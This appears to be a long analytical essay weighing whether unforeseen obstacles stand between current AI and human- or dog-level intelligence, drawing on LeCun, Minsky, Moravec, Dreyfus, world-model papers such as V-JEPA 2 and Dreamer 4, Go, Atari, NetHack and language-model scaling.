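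The argument that unsolved problems mask later ones is most convincing when nothing can substitute for the missing stage, as with Bengio's deep networks. In such cases, masking gives us reason to expect unforeseen obstacles, because no experiment available at the time would have revealed the later problem to forecasters.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that handle both text and images on 85 puzzles that people solve by looking back at a picture repeatedly, such as following a rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1 percent, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 percent. Coding agents, which could write and run their own image-analysis programs, scored between 24.7 and 50.6 percent. But the programs were unreliable on realistic pictures, and the agents often failed to notice when a program had given a wrong result, a failure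 that researchers could not have observed in models that ran no programs.

### Rare failures

Other faults stay hidden because they are rare. If a fault in a driverless car occurs on average once in a million miles, the chance of driving *n* miles without meeting it is about *e*^(−*n*/1,000,000), where *e* here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A fleet therefore has to drive about three million miles to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once. To be equally confident that a repair has worked, engineers need another three million miles without the fault.

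One fault of this kind may not matter much, but a car can have many. Suppose it has 1,000 different faults that each occur once in a million miles, so it fails about every 1,000 miles. If the engineers fix each fault as soon as they see it, they will have fixed about 630 after a million miles, and the car will fail once in 2,700 miles. Two million miles later, 50 faults will remain and the car will fail once in 20,000 miles. The second and third million miles cost as much to drive as the first but reveal far fewer faults.

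However, an engineer who can imagine a rare situation can test it without waiting for it to occur. Psychologists have long used mirrors to study animals, and in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used them to test two robot-control programs. The programs succeeded less often in scenes with one mirror, two mirrors or a mirrored tabletop than in scenes without mirrors. Some robots hit the mirror, some reached for reflected objects, and some misjudged where the real objects were. A robot that worked only in rooms without mirrors might have run for years before anyone discovered these problems. This kind of test takes little effort, but it only finds problems in situations that somebody thinks of.

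Rare failures are mostly a reason to expect problems that are underestimated rather than unforeseen. A forecaster cannot describe the thousandth fault, but she can know that it probably exists and estimate how many remain from the rate at which new ones appear. She also knows what to do about them, as the makers of driverless cars did. A rare failure would be an unforeseen obstacle if it needed a new method rather than another repair, but estimates of how many faults remain don't imply that such a failure exists.

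### Skills that nobody notices

In the late 1960s Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT set out to build a robot that could stack children's blocks using a mechanical hand and a television camera. Minsky describes the work in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. The programs for finding the blocks' edges did not work very well, so the team added others that checked by touch. The robot also had to avoid taking blocks from the tower it was building, something a child would hardly think of as a rule. Minsky wrote that they had found "an unexpected universe of complications" and concluded that we are "least aware of what our minds do best".

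If he is right, a forecaster who lists what a machine must be able to do will remember the things she finds hard, such as chess and algebra, and leave out seeing the chessboard. Minsky observed that people are more aware of simple processes that work badly than of complex ones that work flawlessly. LeCun similarly spoke on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 of complexities in the real world that "we don't even imagine require intelligence". Experts make the same mistake. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), an analysis of the field's repeated overconfidence, quotes Herbert Simon as saying that everything of interest in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, the time it takes to recognize your mother.

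In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers can fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it is difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He explained it by noting that animals have had about a billion years to evolve these skills, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In his view, people find abstract thought hard only because they have not yet mastered it.

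In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that nobody has tested the paradox. AI researchers take little interest in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. They discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so the paradox will seem true whatever the general pattern is. Narayanan adds that people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox, until deep learning brought a breakthrough around 2012. He also argues that reasoning has proved easy for machines only in closed domains such as chess, not in open-ended ones such as law.

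His complaint about selection also applies to Zhang and colleagues' puzzles, because they designed them to defeat a model that takes in a picture only once. *CogToM* (2026) is a somewhat fairer comparison. It tests how well language models work out what other people know, believe and perceive. On most of its tasks, the models' accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answers, which is not what Moravec would have predicted. But on one group of tasks, the experts agreed more than 90 percent of the time while the models averaged only 30 to 80 percent accuracy, with the lowest scores on tasks about perception. Agreement between experts is only a rough measure of how easy a task is, but this evidence suggests that Moravec described an important exception rather than a general rule.

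Narayanan's objection weakens Minsky's claim less than Moravec's. If how easy a task is for people doesn't predict how hard it is for machines, a forecaster who relies on introspection still has a bad list of problems. But she no longer knows which way the list is wrong, and should expect some problems to be much easier than they look.

Unnoticed skills can therefore produce unforeseen obstacles, at least for the first people to attempt something. Minsky recalled the complications of the block-stacking robot as unexpected, although he was writing well over a decade later. The warning has since become famous, so forecasters now have no excuse for leaving perception off their lists. With common sense, Minsky seems to have misjudged the size of a problem he knew about. Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, said that Minsky had once thought roughly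 100,000 facts would be enough, and that a generation later he considered AI the hardest research problem science had ever undertaken. Dreyfus, a philosopher, was one of AI's best-known critics and not a neutral witness.

### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus also argued that early success misleads researchers about where they are going. In 2012 he defined the *first-step fallacy*, a phrase he credited to Bar-Hillel, as the claim that AI research has been moving along a continuum that ends in true AI, so any improvement counts as progress. Mitchell repeats the comparison that Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, made with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get closer to the moon, and would get closer still in a taller tree, without learning that it needs a rocket.

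Computer programs can get stuck in a similar way. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky compared the General Problem Solver to someone who climbs a hill in the dark by always moving up the slope. Such a climber may end up on a small peak, where every step leads down, even though the summit is elsewhere. A research field that rewards whatever beats last year's scores could get stuck the same way. LeCun believes this has happened, and in his 2024 slides he recommends abandoning generative models, which include today's language models. But the argument applies equally to his own work. He reports in the slides that his alternative method does well at recognizing images and the actions in videos, but those results don't show that it leads to human-level AI either.

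Mitchell identifies two more habits that encourage the fallacy. One is what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics" in 1976, such as naming part of a program UNDERSTAND and then believing that it understands. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests. When models outscored people on tests of "reading comprehension", journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading, but the models could often find the answers through statistical shortcuts. A forecaster who believed the headlines would have concluded too early that the problem of reading was solved.

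The other habit is assuming that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites research suggesting that human thought depends on having a body, emotions and a sense of self, and she doubts that anyone can separate these from intelligence. If she is right, a list of purely mental abilities is incomplete. But her evidence comes from people, so it may show only how humans think, not what every intelligent machine needs.

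The first-step fallacy is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it doesn't show that an obstacle exists. Sometimes an early success does lead to much larger ones. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 lasted 12 seconds, and 16 years later an aeroplane crossed the Atlantic without stopping. Critics who name a specific obstacle can also be wrong. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since beaten amateur players. In 2021, Mitchell herself listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, less than two years before ChatGPT made it commonplace.

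The fallacy therefore explains why forecasters stop looking for obstacles, but not whether any exist. The monkey's need for a rocket would be an unforeseen obstacle. Reading is closer to an underestimated problem, because the forecaster had named it but wrongly thought somebody had solved it.

### Parts that work alone but fail together

Much of the effort on Minsky and Papert's robot went into making its parts work together. The camera had to recognize the hand, touch had to confirm what the camera showed, and further programs had to check at every step that the result matched the robot's plan. A list of the robot's parts would not show any of this. LeCun's design for an intelligent agent has six modules, and testing each one separately leaves untested all 57 combinations of two or more, including 15 pairs.

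A planner and a world model can fail together even when both seem to work well. Suppose the planner compares 1,000 plans, all mediocre. The world model correctly predicts a mediocre result for 990 and wrongly predicts an excellent result for the other ten. The model is right 99 percent of the time, but the planner will always choose one of the ten mistakes because it picks the plan with the best predicted result. Searching more plans only gives it more mistakes to choose from. Testing the two separately may not reveal the problem, since the model would do well on randomly chosen plans and the planner would do well with a perfect model.

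This also limits how much engineers can learn by testing the stages of the dinner-table robot one at a time. An engineer who puts the cup into the robot's hand learns how it loads the rack with a well-held cup, but not with one it has picked up slightly crooked. Some faults occur only when the parts work together, so nobody can observe them until all the parts exist and work fairly well. Of the five causes, interaction gives the best reason to expect unforeseen obstacles.

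Still, engineers can often predict roughly what will go wrong. LeCun's 2024 list of problems to solve included planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans in parts of the world where the model is uncertain. Engineers can also train several parts together, so that each adapts to the others' errors. That should remove some bad interactions, but it makes it harder to tell which part caused the rest.

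### How much is hidden

The masking calculation treated the robot's stages as independent, but several obstacles may have a single cause. If finding, reaching, grasping and carrying all depend on how well the robot judges distance, they will tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the robot would reach the rack in 50 percent of trials instead of 6 percent, and one improvement would fix all four stages.

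The failures that Zhang and colleagues found may be related in this way. They argue that noticing a faulty program's mistakes requires the same repeated looking that the models lacked, so a model that learned to look properly might overcome both problems. Later results on a different test, *ROAM-Bench* (2026), are mildly encouraging. The test requires a model to act in a scene to gather the evidence for its answers. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra answered 73.2 percent of the tasks correctly, although 29 tasks were too hard for all seven models.

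Minsky would have expected these obstacles to have fewer common causes. *Examining the Society of Mind* describes his theory that the mind is made of many different mechanisms, with no basic principle underlying them all. If he was right, researchers will have to overcome many obstacles one at a time. The best evidence against him is the progress of language models, in which more data and computing power removed many obstacles at once.

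Theory can also reveal a problem before anyone builds the machine that would run into it. In the 1970s Minsky proposed organizing common-sense knowledge into "frames", each holding the facts that normally matter in one kind of situation, such as a birthday party. Dreyfus had met a similar idea in the philosopher Edmund Husserl's work. Dreyfus writes that it seemed obvious to him that a program would need another frame to recognize which situation it was in, then another to choose that one, and so on without end. He was recalling this later, but Bar-Hillel's appendix on translation shows that people do sometimes foresee such problems in print.

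Research on infants can also help designers foresee obstacles. LeCun showed his Harvard audience a chart, credited to Emmanuel Dupoux, of what infants learn in their first 14 months, including that objects still exist when out of sight, that things need support, and that other people can have false beliefs. Few adults would identify these abilities by introspection, but designers can check a machine for each of them. Mitchell also recommends child development as a guide to what is missing from AI. Such a chart doesn't show how hard the abilities are to build, so designers may still underestimate some obstacles it helps them foresee. It is also unlikely to reveal problems specific to machines, such as a planner that exploits errors in its own world model.

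Even if earlier problems completely hide later ones, there may not be many later ones. Suppose the robot has reached the last stage of its task, setting down a cup, only six times and has broken none. Its engineers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only breakage rates above 39 percent. After 81 cups with none broken, they could rule out rates above 3.6 percent. After six, the last stage may have a serious fault or none at all, and the fact that earlier failures hid it is no reason to expect fifty more problems rather than one.

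In 1982, Minsky argued that until researchers understand how people do ordinary things, they cannot guess how difficult the most outstanding achievements would be for a machine. But he also suspected that anyone who can follow an ordinary conversation already has most of the mental power of the greatest thinkers. If so, the largest obstacle comes early and little may remain after it. LeCun similarly believes that reaching the level of a dog is the hardest part, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of fifty large obstacles.

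## What remains once a machine has a world model

LeCun's 2019 description of an autonomous machine implies that a world model will not be enough. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave the machine four parts: a built-in measure of contentment, a predictor of how content the machine will be, a model of the world, and a module that searches for good actions. A person keeps her hand out of a fire because her world model predicts the burn and her predictor of contentment predicts that it will hurt. LeCun also listed three ways to be stupid, which are failures of the last three parts, so a machine with a perfect world model can still pursue the wrong objective or fail to find good actions.

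Some work will therefore remain after machines learn world models. But LeCun named both of these problems in 2019, so neither is an unforeseen obstacle. Premise 3 holds only if there is an obstacle that nobody has listed. Two places to look for one are games whose rules give a program an exact world model and the learned world models of 2025 and 2026.

### How a machine plans

A good working example is V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot controller that Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built at Meta with LeCun. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), LeCun's alternative to predicting video frames. An encoder turns each camera image into a long list of numbers, called its representation. A predictor then estimates how an action will change those numbers, without ever drawing the next image. An engineer gives the robot a picture of the goal, such as its gripper holding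 a cup, and the system goes through these steps:

1. The encoder computes representations of the current camera image and of the goal picture.
2. The planner draws 800 candidate actions at random.
3. The predictor estimates the representation that each action would lead to.
4. The planner scores each action by how far the predicted representation is from the goal's.
5. It keeps the best candidates, draws 800 new ones similar to them, and repeats this until it has done ten rounds.
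6. The robot carries out the resulting action, takes a new picture and starts again.

The score in step 4 is the sum of the differences between the two lists, and lower is better. If the goal were (4, 2), an action with predicted result (3, 5) would score 1 + 3 = 4, and one with predicted result (4, 3) would score 1 and be chosen. The real lists have about 360,000 numbers each. Choosing one action takes 8,000 predictions, which Assran and colleagues' computer made in 16 seconds.

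Step 6 keeps a small error in the last prediction from doing much harm, because the next picture shows where the gripper really is. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes the same loop as the core of LeCun's design. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the early 1960s. But rocket engineers had equations of motion to work from, and nobody can write down such equations for clearing a table.

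V-JEPA 2-AC looked only one action ahead in these tests. Looking further ahead runs into the exponential growth that defeated the General Problem Solver.

### Why hierarchical planning was unsolved

LeCun's usual example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. He can break the objective of reducing his distance from Paris into getting to the airport and catching a plane. To get to the airport he has to find a taxi, which means going down to the street, which requires standing up from his chair, and so on down to the muscles. He told Fridman in 2024 that planning the whole trip one millisecond of muscle control at a time would take far too much computation. It would also be impossible, because he can't know in advance how long he will wait for a taxi. He has to start with a rough plan and fill in the details as he goes.

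Planning in a hierarchy can greatly reduce the number of plans a machine has to check. If a plan has 1,000 steps with ten options at each, there are 10^1,000 possible plans. Suppose the machine instead chooses ten large steps, divides each into ten medium ones, and divides each of those into ten small ones, with ten options for every step. It then has 111 separate problems (1 + 10 + 100) with 10^10 possible plans each, or about 10^12 plans in all. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would finish in under 20 minutes.

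The saving depends on somebody choosing the right large steps. In the 1970s Earl Sacerdoti's program ABSTRIPS planned the important parts of a task first and the details later, but it relied on a programmer to indicate roughly which conditions mattered most. LeCun wants the machine to learn this itself, but in 2024 he said that nobody knew how to train a system to learn suitable levels of representation.

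His slides from that month show what the training would have to achieve. Each higher level makes longer-term predictions in a more abstract representation, and the state it predicts becomes the goal for the level below. The upper level must therefore leave out details such as the colour of the taxi, keep those that affect the plan, and choose goals that the lower level can reach. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with Google's James Manyika, LeCun outlined how the levels might be trained but said that deciding which level to use for each problem was "a different story".

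LeCun conceded to Fridman that language models can supply the upper levels of a familiar plan, since people also learn most such plans from others. He doubted that the models could do the same for unfamiliar situations, or plan in enough detail to cover movements such as standing up from a chair.

### Games that come with an exact model

In some games, a program can have a perfect world model from the first day, so something other than the lack of one must have delayed progress there. This makes these games a rough natural experiment on premise 3.

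The rules of Go specify exactly what the board will look like after any move. Programmers had been writing Go programs since the 1960s, but known problems with search held them back until AlphaGo.

Another problem appeared only after Go programs had become superhuman. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surround the ring, which KataGo did not defend until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help. In 2024 members of the group tested three kinds of defence and found that new attacks could beat all of them.

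This blind spot in superhuman Go programs is the best evidence the games provide for premise 3. Nobody could have found it before such programs existed. Researchers knew that small, deliberate changes to an image could fool a neural network, but many expected a program that also searched ahead to be much harder to fool. Still, the flaw did not stop Go programs from beating every human who played normally. Whether it counts as an obstacle depends on how reliable human-level AI has to be. Under LeCun's definition it probably counts, since a competent human player would see the ring being surrounded.

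In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer has to climb ladders, cross a room and jump over a skull before he earns any points. The emulator that runs the game is an exact world model, and a program can use it to save a position, try something and go back. Even so, standard search methods that used the emulator this way typically scored nothing. With 18 joystick actions and 12 decisions a second, there are about 10^75 ways to play the next five seconds, and nearly all of them earn no points, so the planner has no basis for choosing among them. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play many Atari games at human level or better, also scored zero on this one.

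Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber largely solved the problem a few years later with Go-Explore. Their program keeps a list of the places it has reached, returns to a promising one by reloading the saved game, and explores from there. It averaged more than 43,000 points, and over 650,000 with hints from its designers. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set without reloading saved positions. Montezuma's Revenge is therefore no longer an obstacle in 2026, but exploration is still difficult in the real world, where a machine can't undo damage by reloading an earlier state.

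NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is a less clean test. Its source code is public, so the rules are fully available, but the player cannot see most of the dungeon or predict the dice. In the formula for a world model, she has *f* but does not know *s*. A winning game usually takes tens of thousands of turns, every dungeon is different, and death is permanent. In a 2021 competition, the best hand-written program scored roughly three times as much as the best neural network, and no program came close to winning. In late 2024, the best language models on the BALROG benchmark made less than 2 percent of the possible progress in NetHack. Models have improved so much since then that these results are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. They do show that exact rules were of limited use to a player who had to explore, remember and guess at what she could not see.

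People also remember these three games because they were hard. In many other Atari games, search with the emulator worked well right away. Games also come with a specified objective, and LeCun expects specifying one to be among the difficulties. The delays came mostly from search, exploration and rare rewards, which researchers could describe beforehand. Only the blind spot in Go looks like an obstacle that became visible after an earlier success.

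### What learned world models could do by 2026

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. First, they hid parts of each clip in more than a million hours of internet video and trained a billion-parameter encoder so that a predictor could estimate the representation of the hidden parts. Then they froze the encoder and trained a smaller predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of its movements. They tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory.

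The arm moved to the target position every time. It grasped a cup in 65 percent of trials and a box in 25 percent, and it picked up and moved the cup in 80 percent and the box in 65 percent. Octo, a system trained to imitate human demonstrations, picked up and moved the cup in 15 percent of trials and the box in 10 percent. The arm's results are impressive for so little robot data, but imprecise. With 20 trials, an observed rate of 80 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. The arm also succeeded more often at picking up and moving the box than at grasping it, which is odd because it has to grasp the box to pick it up. The tests may not have been equally strict.

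For the pick-and-place tasks, the engineers did the high-level planning themselves. They gave the robot pictures of the object in its gripper, the object near its destination, and the finished job. The system switched from one picture to the next after fixed numbers of steps. With only the last picture, the robot could make the scene look more like the goal by moving its empty gripper to the destination, while fetching the object might at first make the scene look less like the goal. Assran and colleagues say that doing without the intermediate pictures will require planning over longer periods.

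The 18 steps of a pick-and-place task took nearly five minutes to compute. Planning with Cosmos, a video-generating model from the chip company Nvidia, took four minutes per action, so each attempt to move one object took more than an hour, and none succeeded. The comparison favours LeCun's approach but is not entirely fair, because Cosmos was so slow that the planner could consider only a tenth as many candidates in each round.

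In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap of Google DeepMind trained an agent, Dreamer 4, to mine diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. They first trained a world model on recorded play, then trained the agent to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally let it practise inside the world model. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds without playing the real game during training, though that doesn't mean it succeeds in most attempts.

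*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier Dreamer that found diamonds by playing Minecraft itself. All of its trained agents found some within 100 million steps, while an experienced human needs about 20 minutes. Learning from recordings matters more for robots, which can hurt people or break things while they practise.

Dreamer 4 also avoids the long search that makes V-JEPA 2-AC slow, because it practises its tasks in advance and then chooses actions directly when it plays. V-JEPA 2-AC, however, can plan for a new goal picture without practising first. Dreamer 4 challenges LeCun's views in another way, since it learns to compress video by reconstructing frames with parts hidden, and he had told Fridman that this kind of training fails to produce good representations. Minecraft is visually much simpler than the real world, so the result doesn't refute him,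 but it suggests that a generative world model can be good enough for some long tasks.

There is also progress on hierarchical planning. *CriticJEPA* (2026) cites two 2026 papers that LeCun wrote with Wancong Zhang and others, "Hierarchical planning with latent world models" and one on learning the levels of a hierarchical world model end to end and using it to plan from images. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a study of self-driving cars, credits Zhang and colleagues with demonstrating the "potential" of hierarchical planning. That is still far from a machine that can take itself to Paris, but LeCun's 2024 statement that nobody knew how to train a system to plan hierarchically is probably out of date. If so, researchers began to make progress on one of the most prominent known open problems within about two years.

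### Which difficulties were new

The papers on learned world models fairly openly describe the difficulties they ran into. Most of these also appear in LeCun's Harvard slides of March 2024, which are a useful dated list to check the difficulties against.

| Difficulty | Recent evidence | Earlier description | Was it new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors build up over many steps | Assran and colleagues | LeCun's 2024 list: planning with inaccurate world models | No |
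| The planner exploits the model's mistakes | Assran and colleagues kept every movement small | LeCun's 2024 list: preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain | No |
| Planning cost grows with the length of the plan | Assran and colleagues | The General Problem Solver | No |
| The encoder gives every image the same representation | Hu and colleagues | LeCun's 2024 slides on collapse | No |
| Distance from the goal is misleading | Hu and colleagues | LeCun's 2024 list: learning the cost | Partly |
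| The representation leaves out physical facts | *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* | A general warning in *Embodied AI Agents* | Mostly |
| Results depend on where the camera is | Assran and colleagues | Long familiar to robot engineers | Only to LeCun's list |

How fast prediction errors build up depends on the task. If *e* is the error so far, each step adds a new error *ε* and multiplies the old one by some factor *L*:

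*e*(*n*+1) = *L* × *e*(*n*) + *ε*

Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by *L* and adds a new error, *ε*, of 1 millimetre. After 20 steps the total error is 20 millimetres if *L* is 1, but 57 millimetres if *L* is 1.1 and only 9 if *L* is 0.9. *L* is low for a marble rolling into a bowl, because the marble ends up at the bottom wherever it started, and high for a leaning tower of blocks. A better model reduces *ε* but can't change how unstable the tower is.

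Researchers have several partial remedies. Assran and colleagues trained their predictor on two steps in a row so it would learn to work from its own output. Hafner and colleagues slightly blurred the past frames that Dreamer 4 worked from, which made it less sensitive to small flaws in its own predictions. They report high-quality sequences of any length. But a sequence can look good and still be wrong, and *AD-E2E-JEPA* notes that it is unclear whether realistic video generators reliably capture physical laws.

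Assran and colleagues limited each of the robot's movements to about 13 centimetres to keep the planner from exploiting the model's mistakes. The training data contained few large movements, so the model's predictions for them were less reliable. The limit works for moving cups, but a robot would have to exceed it to catch one.

Collapse is a risk in any JEPA. The easiest way for the encoder to make its representations predictable is to give every image the same one. The predictor will then always be right, but its predictions will be useless because the representation carries no information about the image. LeCun's slides discuss several remedies, including a penalty if the numbers in the representation vary too little from image to image.

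Remedies of this kind led to a new difficulty. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders that don't collapse but still leave out physical information that a planner needs, and calls this "physical representation laziness". For example, an encoder might distinguish images by their lighting and background but leave out how fast a ball is moving. Its representations would vary enough to satisfy the penalty, but a planner couldn't use them to intercept the ball.

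This is a small but real case of masking, because while an encoder collapses completely, nobody can tell whether it would also have left out the ball's speed. *Embodied AI Agents* had warned in 2025 that the usefulness of such models is limited by which parts of the task their representations capture, but that warning is too general to show researchers what to work on.

The fix in the 2026 paper was to train the encoder on physical quantities as well. This improved prediction and planning, especially when there was little training data, but it gives the system information that LeCun hoped it would learn by observation. The difficulty is minor if more video has the same effect. Otherwise, learning a world model is harder than LeCun thought, which would be an underestimated problem rather than a further obstacle that remains once a machine has a world model.

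Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, found a related problem in the scoring step. The distance between two representations may not reflect how close the robot is to finishing its task. A cup in the right place but upside down could score better than one that needs only a small push. This is a more specific form of the wrong objective, which LeCun listed in 2019 as the second way to be stupid. Their method, SCALE, reshapes the representations and improved planning on manipulation and navigation tasks.

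Other items on LeCun's 2024 list remain open, such as JEPAs that can represent several possible futures. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that researchers have tested one such design only in theory and in toy experiments. The survey also mentions representations that collapse during use rather than during training, and a proposed repair.

On this evidence, people who build world models regularly run into new difficulties, but the published ones are narrow. Most are special cases of problems on LeCun's list, and researchers often announce a difficulty and its repair together. This is weak evidence that new difficulties are easy to repair, because a paper that includes a repair is easier to publish than one that only reports a failure. The tasks are also very short. Having a robot move one cup, with a person choosing the intermediate goals, will not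 reveal much about what would go wrong if it did housework for an afternoon. Premise 3 could still be true, but its best support so far is a blind spot in Go programs and an encoder that learned too little.

### AMI Labs and the level of a dog

LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, where he is executive chairman. In March 2026, the company announced that it had raised about a billion dollars to develop world models. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun said he was devoting all his efforts to systems that find an abstract representation of what they observe and make predictions within that representation. Investors evidently find the plan promising, but their funding isn't evidence that it will work.

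LeCun also told Manyika that the field needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" before it reaches advanced machine intelligence or superintelligence. That is far fewer than fifty. The phrase may have been casual, or he may have become more optimistic since 2019. He still did not expect the remaining work to be easy. He called it a scientific question on which nobody has a monopoly of good ideas, and dismissed the idea that ten people working in secret could settle it within a few years.

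His belief that reaching the level of a dog is the hardest part seems harder to reconcile with the comparison to mountains, in which each peak hides what is behind it. In December 2025 he said that a machine at that level would have most of the ingredients of human-level AI. But if the later obstacles are still hidden, he can't know that the first one is the hardest.

Both claims can be true if most of the hidden obstacles come before machines reach dog-level intelligence. Besides a world model, a dog has objectives of its own, remembers where it buried a bone, explores, and plans a route around a fence. It does all this at once and in real time, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds for each movement. An unforeseen problem could turn up in closing any of the gaps between V-JEPA 2-AC and a dog. On this reading, premise 3 is mainly about getting from a world model to animal-level intelligence,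 and LeCun expects fewer surprises after that.

His remarks to Manyika support this interpretation. By advanced machine intelligence he means the kind seen in animals and humans, which need not be human-level, so he expects to need the breakthroughs even for a machine that only matches an animal. This interpretation would also explain why he moved so easily between dog-level and human-level intelligence in his December 2025 estimate. If most of the work comes before machines match a dog, the dates for matching a dog and matching a human should be fairly close together.

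Evolution gives his view some support. Mammals had existed for about 200 million years before the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, six or seven million years ago. Whatever makes human intelligence different evolved late, in a brain that could already see, move and plan. Language models write fluently but can't do simple physical tasks that a dog can, such as fetching a stick. This also suggests that some of the abilities that separate people from dogs are easier to build than the ones people and dogs share.

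Neither argument shows that little work remains once machines reach dog-level intelligence. Evolution may have needed little time for a change that engineers will find very hard to reproduce, and it had the advantage of starting from a working ape. LeCun's confidence about the later stages also conflicts with his general warning that researchers can't count obstacles they haven't reached. Under that warning, he could still call dog-level intelligence the hardest part he can see. But the stronger claim, that a dog-level machine would have most of what it needs for human-level intelligence, is a forecast about stages researchers haven't reached, so the argument he has used against other people's forecasts since 2019 applies to it too.

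## What the progress of language models says about the argument

LeCun expected machines to learn about the world mainly from video, but most of the progress in AI since 2019 has come from self-supervised learning on text. Language models therefore test his argument on an approach he did not recommend. If premise 1 is right, success with text should have revealed problems nobody had planned for. If the reasoning behind premise 3 is right, such problems should still be appearing now that the models can write, reason and operate a computer. On a rival view, one general method can remove many obstacles at once, including some that nobody has listed.

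### One method for many problems

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, presented the rival view in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), five months before LeCun described his mountains to Fridman. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation work best in the end, by a large margin. During any one project, available computing power hardly changes, so researchers improve their programs by building in what they know about chess or speech. Over a somewhat longer period, computing becomes so much cheaper that a simpler program with less built-in knowledge outperforms theirs.

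If Sutton is right, a list of obstacles consists partly of things people would have to build by hand, so it exaggerates the work left if a machine can learn them instead. The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed within days, pointing out in *A Better Lesson* that people still supply much of the ingenuity. For example, convolutional networks, which LeCun helped to invent, recognize images well partly because their designers built in the fact that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture.

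The *scaling hypothesis* applies Sutton's lesson to neural networks. It holds that they will generalize better and gain new abilities as they take in more data and computing power. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, depends on the number of its adjustable parameters, *N*. Given enough data, they found

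loss ∝ *N*^(−0.076)

so a model with ten times the parameters has a loss about 16 percent lower, and one with a hundred times the parameters about 30 percent lower. The formula does not predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced that May, was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. After seeing a few examples, it could do many tasks it had not been specifically trained for. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern admits that he was among the many people surprised that such an increase did not bring diminishing returns. But the first reaction was unfriendly, and in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* he recalls much scoffing at the waste of training so large a model for moderate gains on benchmarks. A sceptical essay, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, forecast that bigger models would remain weak at abstract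 reasoning compared with their other abilities.

Winograd schemas are a good example of an obstacle that language models overcame through scale. They are sentences like LeCun's about the trophy that does not fit in the suitcase because "it" is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes what "it" refers to, so a program can't rely on grammar. Hector Levesque proposed them as a test of machine intelligence in 2011 because he believed a program would need common sense to pass. In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58 percent right, not much better than guessing. GPT-3 got nearly 90 percent without being given the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought translation would need. Many of the sentences had appeared in its training text, but leaving those out lowered its score by less than three points.

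LeCun underestimated how much a model could learn from text. In 2022 he told Fridman that if you push a table, the object on it moves too, and that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering what happens to the object. LeCun had predicted that they could not learn even the answer from text, though a correct answer doesn't prove that they have a good model of physics.

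### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the ARC-AGI tests to resist this kind of progress. In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules are new to the solver, so having read a lot helps little. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent.

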